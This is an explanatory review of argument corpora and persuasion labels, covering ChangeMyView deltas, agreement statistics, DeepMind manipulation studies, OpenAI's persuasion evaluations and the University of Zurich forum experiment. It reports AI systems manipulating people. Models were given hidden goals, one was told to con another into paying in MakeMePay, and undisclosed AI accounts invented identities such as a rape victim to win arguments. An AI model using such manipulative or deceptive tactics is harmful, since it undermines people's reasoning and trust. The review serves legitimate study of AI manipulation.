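# Persuasive success as a label: argument corpora that record opinion change, convincingness and quality, and what they can say about manipulation by AI

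## Three ways to label a persuasive message

An annotated corpus is a collection of texts that people or programs have labelled. In a corpus of arguments, a label might be the name of a rhetorical device, a score for clarity, or a note that the argument won somebody over. Researchers use such corpora to count things, to train software to label new texts in the same way, and to check how well the software does it. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 datasets that bear on how good or persuasive arguments are. People labelled 82 of them by hand. For another 18, programs gathered what users of a website had already done, such as voting for a debater. The remaining three combined the two methods.

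Conversations with AI systems are a newer kind of text to label. Companies that build large language models want to know before release whether a model manipulates its users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with a model that had a hidden goal; others read static information cards. The team recorded how people's beliefs and choices differed afterwards, which it calls efficacy. For the policy conversations, it also recorded how often the model's replies contained one of eight manipulative cues, which it calls propensity. A second language model counted the cues, after the team had compared its labels with 5,401 from crowd-workers and others from experts.

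*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) labelled 6,000 everyday AI conversations for persuasive techniques, again mostly using a language model. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) showed users the labels while they were still talking to a model. The interface flagged any of 17 manipulative tactics in the model's replies, along with the incentive behind them. Among 488 participants, those who saw the flags moved 78% less towards the model's hidden goal than those who did not.

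The law gives another reason to care exactly what a label measures. Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Before releasing a model, a developer can observe its behaviour fairly easily but can hardly observe the harm.

A label on a persuasive message can record how the message tried to persuade, whether it worked, or whether it was a good argument.

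A tactic label answers the question about means. It names a device in the message, such as a guilt appeal or false urgency.

An effect-based label marks whether a message succeeded, whatever means it used. Some of these labels record a change in the person addressed. That person says they changed their mind, rates their opinion before and after the message, votes, or gives money. On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, for example, a poster awards a "delta" to a reply that changed their view. Other corpora use a convincingness label, for which a reader judges how convincing an argument is, whether or not it changed the reader's own opinion.

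A quality label records a rater's judgment of how well an argument meets a standard of good reasoning or good discussion. Argument researchers usually divide that standard into cogency (sound support), effectiveness (power to persuade) and reasonableness (contribution to settling the issue).

### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Rational persuasion is influence through reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts the person's reasoning. Both definitions concern the means of influence, regardless of whether it succeeds or leaves the person better or worse off.

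Akbulut and colleagues draw a similar line. On their account, rational persuasion changes a person's mind only if the evidence survives that person's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for example by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. Their framework comes from an earlier paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which defines manipulative output as output likely to change beliefs or behaviour by such means. Because the change only has to be likely, a message can meet this definition without changing anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

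Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this includes subliminal advertising (if it worked) but excludes guilt trips, which the target usually notices. Loosening it to cover any non-rational influence makes it include too much, such as dressing up for a job interview. The second defines manipulation as trickery that leads the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or undue guilt. This fits nagging and peer pressure badly, because nobody need be fooled. The third defines it as pressure that stops short of coercion, which fits nagging well but explains little about deceit. Some philosophers conclude that no single definition will do.

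The definition used here sits closest to the bypassing and trickery accounts, and it leaves plain nagging at the edge. That is a cost. What it gets right for the purpose of labelling is that it separates how a message works from what it achieves. Manipulation can fail. It can also do the target good, and most writers on the subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, do not think that the benefit alone makes it innocent. (Strictly, a message that moves nobody has influenced nobody, so with a failed message the word "manipulation" applies to the attempt.)

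*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* describes the distinction as important in theory but "hard to sustain in practice", because many exchanges contain both kinds of influence. A tactic label therefore often fits a sentence or a single reply better than a whole conversation.

### Dana and the bridge

Suppose Dana wants her town to keep an old bridge, and three people who want it gone each write her a message. Message A cites a true inspection report that found corroded supports. Message B cites a report that its author made up, with the same finding. Message C cites no report and tries to make Dana feel guilty for putting her fondness for the bridge ahead of her neighbours. In three otherwise identical versions of the story, Dana reads a different one of these messages. A and B each change her mind, and C does not.

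| | Message A: true report | Message B: invented report | Message C: guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic label | Appeal to evidence | Appeal to evidence, or fabricated evidence if the coder checks | Guilt appeal |
| Effect-based label | Persuaded | Persuaded | Did not persuade |
| Quality label | Good | Good, or bad if the rater checks | Poor |
| Manipulation, by means | No | Yes | Yes, attempted |

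Column B is the difficult case because its message can match A's word for word, apart from the name of the report. From the text alone, a coder will tag both as appeals to evidence and a rater will mark both as well supported. Romberg and colleagues describe a cogent argument as one whose premises are, among other things, rationally worthy of belief. B's premise seems to meet that condition until someone looks outside the text, in the town archive, and finds no such report.

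The label also depends on which tactics are on the list. The eight cues in the DeepMind experiments are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, inducing doubt about one's surroundings, inducing doubt about one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A coder using this list will flag C but not B, because none of the cues covers an invented source. Yet Akbulut and colleagues include misrepresented information in their definition of manipulation. They chose the cues after consulting outside experts, but the list is not exhaustive, so a message that shows none of them is not necessarily rational persuasion.

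Dana's conclusion about the supports happens to be true even if B convinced her, because the real report found the same corrosion. Someone who judged manipulation by its results could therefore find nothing wrong with B. But B is still manipulation when judged by its means, because Dana believed that an inspector had looked at the supports and written B, and she had no fair chance to find out otherwise from the text.

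C is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative when they are about to do something seriously wrong. If Dana knew the bridge was likely to collapse under a school bus and campaigned for it anyway, some guilt would be fitting, and a message that prompted it would be closer to moral argument. Two careful coders could label the same message differently.

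### When coders disagree

A split of that kind is common enough that researchers need a way of measuring it. The obvious measure is the share of messages on which two coders give the same label, but that share flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

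Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* that alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly, because observed disagreement is 0. Alpha is 0 when they disagree as often as chance would predict, because observed disagreement then equals expected disagreement. It is negative when they disagree more often than that.

Suppose two coders each judge whether ten messages contain a guilt appeal. Both answer yes on three messages, both answer no on five, and they disagree on two, so observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.200. Expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from all 20, without replacement, would differ. With 8 yeses and 12 noes, that chance is (2 × 8 × 12) / (20 × 19), or about 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.200/0.505, or about 0.60.

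By a common convention in content analysis, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between about 0.67 and 0.80, and set aside anything lower. Agreement on eight messages out of ten does not meet the 0.80 threshold. In Krippendorff's ten-item example, two coders agree on six items and alpha is 0.095, barely above chance.

Alpha falls further when a label is rare. Suppose the coders still disagreed on two of the ten messages but both answered no on the other eight. The pooled answers would then be 2 yeses and 18 noes, expected disagreement would drop to 0.189, and alpha would be about −0.06. The coders would still agree on eight out of ten messages, but never that a guilt appeal was present. This matters for AI conversations because the devices researchers look for can be rare. When Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a hidden goal but no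 instruction to use manipulative cues, only 8.8% of its replies contained any of the eight cues.

Alpha also works for scales, where it counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one, so similar values are hard to compare. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study in which participants' beliefs shifted by 15.8 percentage points on average, two trained annotators rated how manipulative 17 of the AI conversations were, from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating to six of them (35.3%), and alpha was 0.61. The invented coders above reached almost the same alpha by agreeing on eight messages out of ten. With only 17 conversations, a couple of different ratings would also have changed alpha noticeably.

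Instead of alpha, *Spontaneous Persuasion* reports kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement. Two experts labelled 53 AI replies separately and then met to settle their differences. Kappa was 0.847 with all decisions pooled and 0.597 with each technique weighted equally. This gap usually means that the coders agreed well on the common techniques and less well on some of the uncommon ones. Both values measure agreement after the discussion, so they are weak evidence of how closely two coders would agree without conferring.

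*CogManip* (2026) collected manipulation scores from human annotators and an AI judge for 1,680 dialogues, and the raw scores differed widely. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the judge's mostly stayed between 20 and 40. After rescaling each person's scores to the same average and spread, the study found a correlation of 0.459 between the human and AI scores and interpreted it as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. That interpretation seems generous, because a correlation of that size means the two sets of scores share about a fifth of their variation, and the rescaling had already removed differences in level that a measure of agreement would have penalized.

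Even perfect agreement would not show that the labels are right, since two coders could both tag Message B as an appeal to evidence and miss the fabrication. Low agreement need not mean careless work. Romberg and colleagues argue that several valid assessments of one argument may exist, and that corpora should keep each person's label instead of publishing only the majority's. Of the 103 datasets they reviewed, 24 keep individual labels.

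### Two claims to test

Labels of success look attractive because coders may disagree over whether C is a guilt trip or a fair reproach, whereas Dana either changed her mind or did not, and she knows which. This is the reasoning behind the claim that effect-based labels are a less subjective basis for coding AI influence than checklists of tactics. Testing the claim means asking who supplies each label, what that person can observe, and how well different people agree.

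The other, more ambitious claim is that effect-based labels can tell manipulation from good argument. This requires messages that persuade by manipulation to get different labels from messages that persuade on their merits, but messages A and B get the same label. A single made-up case cannot show how often that happens in real corpora, or whether a finer record of success, such as how long Dana's new opinion lasts, would distinguish the two.

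## Opinion change stated by the person persuaded: the ChangeMyView deltas

The simplest way to find out whether a message changed someone's mind is to ask them. People who post an opinion on ChangeMyView volunteer this information when they award a delta to a reply that changed their view. These deltas are the best-known example of recorded opinion change in argument research. Companies and academics have since used the forum to judge how persuasive AI systems are, and have probably had more trouble than they expected.

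### The forum's rules

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes the rules that moderators enforced when the forum had about 211,000 subscribers (by late 2024 it had some four million). Posters accept that they may be wrong, or want help changing their view. They must give their reasons in at least 500 characters and respond promptly to the people who argue with them, whom researchers call challengers. Challengers must make a proper case and may not reply with only a link.

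To award a delta, the poster answers the reply with the Greek letter (Δ) and explains why and how their view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and keeps a running total for each challenger. The forum displays that total next to the challenger's username.

This arrangement helps researchers in two ways. Several people try to change the same person's mind about the same opinion, so researchers can compare their replies without differences between posters or topics affecting the result. The poster also credits a particular reply, whereas ratings of their opinion before and after reading a whole discussion would not show which reply had changed their mind.

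The absence of a delta is harder to interpret. The poster may have found the reply unconvincing, never read it, or changed their mind without saying so. The positive labels in a corpus built on deltas are therefore fairly reliable, but the negative labels are much less so.

### Pairing a winner with a loser

Tan and colleagues collected the forum's discussions from January 2013, when it opened, to August 2015. They looked for patterns in 18,363 discussions, with more than 1.1 million posts and replies, and tested what they found on another 2,263 discussions from the last four months. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, takes its discussions from this collection.

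Other readers can award deltas too, but Tan and colleagues counted only those from original posters whose accounts still existed. Posters who gave at least one delta gave 1.5 on average, so more than one commenter can succeed in the same discussion.

To compare winners with losers fairly, the researchers wanted replies that made roughly the same point. For each challenger who won a delta, they looked in the same discussion for a challenger who had not won one and whose opening reply used the most similar words. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index:

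Jaccard(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of words in the two opening replies, leaving out very common words such as "the" and "of". The top of the fraction is the number of words that occur in both replies, and the bottom is the number of different words that occur in either. The score ranges from 0, when the sets share no words, to 1, when they are identical.

Suppose Dana posts her opinion of the bridge on the forum. The reply that wins her delta reduces to the words *inspectors, found, corroded, supports, bridge*. Another challenger's reply reduces to *corroded, supports, threaten, bridge, traffic*. The two share three of their seven different words, which gives 3/7, or about 0.43. A third reply, *repairs, cost, town, taxes, bridge*, shares one word of nine with the winner, or about 0.11. The second reply scores higher because it also argues from the state of the supports,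 so it is paired with the winner and the third is not used.

Tan and colleagues kept only opening replies of at least 50 words, which removes clarifying questions. Each discussion had to have at least ten challengers and at least three unsuccessful attempts before the poster's last reply, so that the poster was likely to have seen a fair number of arguments that did not work. This left 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing. The task for a program or a person is to pick the winner in each pair.

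One of their examples shows how hard this can be. A poster argued that people should be able to drive at whatever speed they like, provided they are not reckless. One challenger asked who decides what counts as reckless and how courts would assign blame after a crash. Another described coming up behind a car doing 40 miles an hour on the highway, with barely enough time to react, and argued that speed limits let drivers predict one another. Both replies are sensible, and the second, which was longer, won the delta.

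Winning replies tend to be longer, which complicates the comparison because a longer reply may contain better reasons or may just look like more effort. Matching the pairs on both wording and length would have left too few, so the researchers ran an extra test in which they cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Any feature that still distinguishes winners after the cut must reflect something besides length. The researchers point out that a feature that no longer distinguishes them may also reflect more than length, because cutting can remove a good part of the argument.

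### How well the winner can be predicted

Since every pair has one winner and one loser, guessing gets half of them right. A program using only the word count of the opening replies got about 60% right. The most useful other features measured, in various ways, how many words the reply shared with the original post, and a program using only those features got 65.1% right.

| Text the program compared | Word count alone | Overlap with the original post |
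|---|---|---|
| Opening replies | about 60% | about 65% |
| Opening replies cut to equal length | 50% | about 64% |
| Everything the challenger wrote in that exchange | about 66% | about 71% |

(Tan and colleagues give the gains over word count, 14 and 5 percentage points, for the second and third rows, and the last column adds them on.)

The middle row is the most informative because cutting the replies to equal length makes word count useless but barely weakens the comparison with the original post. The strongest signal in that comparison was that winning replies shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the post than losing replies did. Winning replies were closer to the post in common words such as articles and prepositions. The researchers suggest that content words not found in the post can be a sign of new information or a new perspective, which seems plausible, although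 they claim no causal explanation for their findings.

Winning replies also contained more links and used calmer words, and both differences remained after replies were cut to equal length. Hedges such as "it could be" were also more common in winning replies.

An accuracy of 65.1% on 807 pairs means about 525 right and 282 wrong. Word counts and overlaps therefore say something real about which reply wins, but they leave a large part of it unexplained. The remainder presumably includes the quality of the reasoning, but the corpus is poorly suited to studying that. Tan and colleagues matched the pairs on wording precisely so that they could study how people argue, and they left reasoning strategies for other work. (Among those who have since tried to predict deltas from rhetorical strategies are Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*.)

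These features also don't measure whether a reply is honest. If the author of Dana's message B posted it with a link to the invented report, the program would count that link, and it treats more links as a sign of a winning reply.

### What else goes into a delta

The label belongs to a reply, but the text of the reply is only one of the things that decide whether it gets one.

In discussions that attracted at least ten challengers, the first two to arrive were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Because experienced members might simply be quicker, Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only first-time participants, and early arrival still helped. One likely reason is that a poster who has already credited an argument has little cause to credit it again when someone else makes it later. If so, some of the losers in the corpus made good arguments too late. This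 probably does not distort the pairs very much, since a program given only the order of arrival picked the winner in only 54.3% of the training pairs.

Challengers who had some exchange with the poster succeeded more often, but none of the 129 challengers who replied six times or more in a one-to-one exchange won a delta. Posters who are easily persuaded give their delta early, and the exchange ends there, so the long exchanges are left with posters who were not going to change their minds. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that long conversations put people off.

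A challenger's reputation also matters. In *Influence via Ethos* (2020), Manzoor, Chen and colleagues studied more than a million debates spanning seven years and estimated that ten additional reputation points raise the chance of success by 31% over the platform's average. If the average were 3%, the chance would rise to about 3.9%.

Skilled debaters earn more points, so a study like this has to separate the effect of reputation from the effect of skill. Manzoor and colleagues used language models to hold the text of the arguments constant, and used the competition each challenger had faced in earlier debates as a source of accidental differences in reputation. Of two equally able people, the one who happened to face more rivals will have collected fewer points. Comparing the two isolates the effect of reputation if the earlier competition affects the current debate only through the points,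 an assumption nobody can fully check. The version of *Influence via Ethos* accepted by *Management Science* gives the same 31%.

A later experiment avoids the assumption. In *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022) obtained the consent of the forum's moderators and hid the delta totals of about half of 19,965 challengers, chosen at random, from December 2020 to March 2021. The forum's software restored a total whenever the challenger won another delta, so the researchers ran a script every minute to hide it again.

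| Deltas before the experiment | Challengers | Effect of hiding the total on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 18,892 | No detectable change |
| 10 to 39 | 844 | Up 1.2 percentage points (84% higher) |
| 40 or more | 229 | Down 2.3 percentage points (41% lower) |

The relative changes look large because the success rates are low, at about 1.4% for the middle group and 5.7% for the top group when their totals were visible. The researchers suggest that posters notice a middling total and think less of its owner, but take a very large one as a sign of expertise. The middle group's result doesn't fit well with the idea that reputation always helps, which the 31% might seem to support. Some of this may also be noise, since the top group is small and its result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.043).

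Still, both studies suggest that the number beside a challenger's name affects who gets a delta. In the experiment, a high total helped challengers who wrote at length more than those who wrote briefly, which fits the theory that people rely on reputation when there is a lot to read. It is debatable whether this is a failure of reasoning, since trusting someone with a good record can be a reasonable way to save time. But a record on ChangeMyView reflects past success at persuading people, which a skilled manipulator could also have.

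The label also depends on who chooses to post. People who post on ChangeMyView have acknowledged that they may be wrong, and Tan and colleagues warn that persuasion may look different where people are less open-minded. Even on the forum, posters gave no delta in about 70% of the discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster. Predicting which posters would change their minds was harder than predicting which reply would persuade a poster. In a pilot study, people did no better than chance at identifying persuadable posters, and the researchers' program scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more persuadable posters tended to write "I" rather than "we" and to use calmer words.

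Finally, a delta doesn't record how much an opinion changed. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the Zurich team's write-up of its experiment on the forum, illustrates the system with a lightly edited discussion in which the poster argues that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. One commenter warns that unequal pay causes resentment among colleagues, and the poster awards a delta for bringing up factors the poster had ignored. Another commenter proposes paying all teachers more, and the poster agrees and awards a second delta. The poster doesn't retract the original opinion in either case. A researcher counting deltas would record two successes, the same as for two complete reversals.

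The success rate depends heavily on whether one counts discussions, attempts or direct replies. The poster gave a delta in about 30% of the discussions that Tan and colleagues examined, while the challengers in the status experiment, all of whom had won before, succeeded in 2,248 of 37,524 attempts, or 6%. The Zurich team counted 2.7% of direct replies as successful. The three figures also come from different years. Comparing an AI system's rate from one kind of count with a human rate from another will mislead.

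### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report published with its o1 model, uses ChangeMyView to measure how persuasive the company's models are. OpenAI collected posts from the forum along with "existing persuasive human responses" and prompted its models to reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then read a post with one reply, from either a person or a model, and used a rubric to grade the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI gathered 3,000 of these evaluations.

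The score is the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model got a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini all scored roughly 80 to 90%, which OpenAI describes as the top 80–90th percentile of humans. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for results above the 95th percentile. The *o3-mini System Card* uses the same procedure and reports the same range for o3-mini.

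So the score rests on third-party judgments of convincingness, not on deltas. No forum poster awarded a delta to a model in this test. The evaluators had never posted the opinion in question and may not have held it. Deltas affect the score, at most, through the choice of human replies. OpenAI explains in the same passage that successful replies earn deltas, which suggests that it used deltas to pick its "persuasive" replies, but it does not say so explicitly.

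This changes what the percentile means, because a reply can impress an onlooker without persuading the person who holds the opinion, particularly if that person has heard the argument before. The percentile also ranks replies rather than people, so a model at 85% wrote replies that usually got better grades than a collection of persuasive comments, but it wasn't necessarily more persuasive than 85% of humans. If all the comments had won deltas, they were harder to beat than ordinary replies.

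Ties are a smaller problem, though they can change the score a good deal on a five-point scale. If a model's replies all get a 4, while half of the human replies get a 3 and half get a 4, the model's reply wins 50% of comparisons and ties in the rest. Counting each tie as half a win raises the score to 75%. OpenAI's description of the test gives no rule for ties.

OpenAI listed the ChangeMyView test under "argumentative reasoning" and used a separate game, MakeMePay, for manipulation. One model plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. OpenAI tells the con artist to manipulate the other player into paying. Before OpenAI applied its safety measures, o3-mini obtained a payment in 79% of 1,000 conversations, but only 9% of the available money. A payment is a clearer measure of success than a grade from 1 to 5, though the player being persuaded is also a model.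 Only the instruction to the con artist makes this a test of manipulation, because a model that got its payment by asking politely would score the same.

Based on these and two other tests, OpenAI rated both o1 and o3-mini "Medium" for persuasion. It concluded that the models wrote about as persuasively as people but did not outperform top human writers.

### Persuasion leaves the Preparedness Framework

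That rating was part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The original beta version had four categories of risk, each graded from low to critical: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, drops persuasion from its tracked categories, which are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is also missing from a new list of research categories, which covers risks that OpenAI wants to understand better before tracking them.

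To qualify for tracking under the new version, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to harm; OpenAI must be able to measure the capability in a way that closely tracks that harm; the harm must be severe; it must not have been possible with existing tools; and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

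thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes OpenAI's stated reason for excluding persuasion, which is that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". They might not, because influence on opinions usually builds up over many conversations, and its contribution to any particular disaster is hard to trace. The ChangeMyView score would not help much with the second criterion either, since an evaluator's grade for an essay on speed limits is weak evidence about whether persuasion could cause thousands of deaths. But this argument depends partly on where OpenAI set the bar, and a category that is hard to measure can still be dangerous.

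OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it will handle persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach" and might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The blogger thezvi called the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive" and reported that OpenAI's own o3 model, when asked, gave an answer in favor of restoring the persuasion category.

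Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again because of concerns about cybersecurity, not persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which classifies the company's newest model, links to the 2025 update, so the company was still applying the existing framework on 1 September.

### The University of Zurich experiment

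Unlike OpenAI, researchers at the University of Zurich collected deltas for AI replies from real posters. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how, from November 2024 to March 2025, they used semi-automated accounts to reply to 1,061 posts on the forum. The posters did not know that a language model had written the replies.

A program first removed posts that required knowledge of recent events. The researchers then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three kinds of reply, balancing the groups by topic and reading difficulty:

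- In the generic condition, the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- In the personalized condition, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's previous posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models writing the reply received these guesses.
- In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on past comments that had won deltas.

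For each post, the system produced 16 candidate replies and chose one through a knockout tournament judged by a language model. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes. According to the abstract, a researcher checked every reply for harmful or unethical content.

| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
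| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human comparison | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers conclude that their AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Random assignment makes the comparison among the three AI conditions fairly solid. The comparison with humans is weaker, because nobody assigned posts at random to human or AI challengers. The human figure comes from ordinary direct replies, some of them presumably written quickly, while the AI system discarded fifteen drafts for each one it posted.

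Some of the general confounds with deltas apply here too. The accounts replied early, when challengers do best, although the researchers report that their results held after they accounted for the time between post and reply. An account that wins deltas also has a growing total displayed beside its name. More than half of the posts (583 of 1,061) were excluded from the analysis because they were later deleted. If posters who felt they had lost the argument, or who were annoyed by it, were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining 478 are a skewed sample, though the direction of the skew is hard to guess.

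The community-aligned replies came from a model trained on thousands of successful comments, which is the obvious way to use delta labels. They won deltas about half as often as replies from models without that training. The three conditions did not all use the same models (the generic and personalized replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1), so the training may not be the whole reason. The result still fits the confounds above, because the comments that won deltas include short, early and lucky ones, and a model trained to imitate winning comments imitates those too.

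The abstract also reports that the personalized condition had a higher success rate than 99% of members who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. This percentile is not comparable with OpenAI's 80–90%, because the Zurich figure compares the AI's rate of winning deltas from posters with each member's rate, while OpenAI's compares evaluators' grades of individual replies. The higher Zurich figure therefore does not show that models improved between the two tests, or that the Zurich system was better.

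The experiment became public in April 2025, when the forum's moderators told members about it and objected that nobody had asked for their consent. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI-generated comments. The moderators also listed identities the accounts had invented, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. Their abstract, written while the experiment was still running, shows that they planned to keep it secret until it ended and then inform the community. The status experiment of 2020–21, on the same forum, had the moderators' agreement, but it involved hiding a number, a much milder intervention than pretending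 to be a rape victim.

The invented identities also affect what the deltas mean. Someone who changes their mind because a reply seems to come from a trauma counsellor with relevant experience has been deceived about the evidence, much as Dana is by message B. The poster's delta would be sincere and the label accurate, since the view did change. But the abstract reports success by condition, not by whether a reply claimed a false identity, so its 18.0% and 16.8% combine deltas won by argument with any won by fabrication, in unknown proportions.

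After the complaints, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and told reporters that the team had decided not to publish its results. Retraction Watch, a site that follows problems in scientific publishing, hosts the extended abstract, which has not had the peer review a full paper would get.

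## Measured change: ratings before and after, audience votes and donations

Posters choose whether to award a delta, and a delta does not show how far the poster's opinion moved. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking every reader the same question before and after a message. They can also record actions such as switching a vote or donating money.

Four datasets show the range of these methods. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) built the Persuasion and Personality corpus in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, using workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Durmus and Cardie (2019) collected ten years of debates from Debate.org, a website whose users argued in pairs while other users voted, in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation*. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released ratings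 of arguments written by people and by language models. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) describe these ratings in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) recorded how much money people gave to a charity after a stranger tried to persuade them, in *Persuasion for Good*.

| Dataset | Who answers, and what | What one row contains | Size |
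|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and Personality | A reader answers a question such as "Should the death penalty be allowed?" on a slider, before and after reading a short text | The reader's personality scores, the topic, the text and both answers | 5,185 responses |
| Debate.org | A voter gives their own stance before and after the debate, and names the better debater on four counts | The voter, the debate, both stances and the four verdicts | 199,210 votes |
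| Anthropic | A reader rates agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, before and after reading an argument for it | The claim, the argument and both ratings | 3,939 rows |
| Persuasion for Good | Both people in a conversation privately enter how much of their pay they will give | The conversation, both people's survey answers and both amounts | 1,017 dialogues |

### Ratings before and after reading

Lukin and colleagues tested whether short online arguments could change minds, and whose. They took quotation-and-reply pairs from a discussion forum and chose those that annotators had rated most emotional or most factual. In one factual exchange about the death penalty, the reply corrects a claim about costs by noting that the drugs for an execution in Texas cost $86.08 in 2002. In an emotional one, the writer insists that anyone who breaks into a home and threatens a family deserves serious injury.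 For comparison, other readers saw a professional summary of the arguments on both sides from the website ProCon.org.

The team had already given 637 workers a ten-question personality test. Researchers can download the resulting profiles, the exchanges and the readers' responses from UC Santa Cruz's corpus page, *The Persuasion and Personality Corpus* (2017), so they can study the audience as well as the text.

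| Text | Average change, readers with moderate views | Average change, readers with extreme views |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Factual exchange | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Emotional exchange | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Readers counted as "entrenched" if their first answer was within half a point of either end of the scale. Across all the texts, entrenched readers moved 0.43 points on average and the others 0.51. How far they moved also varied more among entrenched readers, which suggests that most hardly moved while a few moved a long way. The balanced summaries changed opinions more than either kind of exchange.

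These numbers are hard to interpret. Lukin and colleagues describe a slider running from −5 to 5 but define the extremes on a scale from 1 to 5, and half a point is a much smaller step on the first scale than on the second. The direction of the change is also unclear. A balanced summary argues for both sides, so there is no obvious reason for its readers to all move the same way, and the positive averages probably measure how far each reader moved in either direction. If so, some of the measured change is only imprecision, because the slider recorded hundredths of a point and a reader who means to give the same answer twice will rarely leave it in exactly the same place.

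To study personality, the researchers trained a program to predict whether a reader would move strongly one way, strongly the other way, or not much. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the program finds more of the cases in each group and wrongly includes fewer others. Adding the readers' personality scores raised F1 from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges, but only from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual ones and from 0.51 to 0.52 for summaries. Lukin and colleagues conclude that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more easily convinced by emotional arguments. The scores support only the weaker claim that personality helps to predict how people respond to emotional arguments, because the program would have improved just as much if agreeable people had been unusually hard to move.

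Anthropic's dataset avoids the problem of direction because each argument supports a particular claim, so a rise in agreement is a shift toward the argument's position. Its weakness is the seven-point scale, which may miss a small increase in agreement and cannot record any increase for a reader who starts at 7. Labruna and colleagues use the data to train programs that predict a reader's final rating from the claim, the argument and the first rating. Such a program can do well without modelling persuasion, since repeating the first rating is correct for every reader whose rating did not change.

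### Votes before and after a debate

Intelligence Squared, a series of public debates, asks its audience to vote before and after the speeches, and the side that gains more support wins. This rule rewards persuasion rather than prior popularity. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) describes several earlier studies that predicted the winners of debates decided by this kind of vote. In such a corpus, each row is a whole debate, with its transcript and the audience's vote totals.

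Audience vote totals do not show how many people switched sides. Suppose that before a debate, in a hall of 100 people, 30 support the motion, 30 oppose it and 40 are undecided. Afterwards 45 support it, 50 oppose it and 5 are undecided, so the opposition wins by gaining 20 votes to its rivals' 15. Perhaps 35 undecided people chose a side and nobody else moved. But the totals would be the same if 12 supporters had also become opponents and 12 opponents had become supporters.

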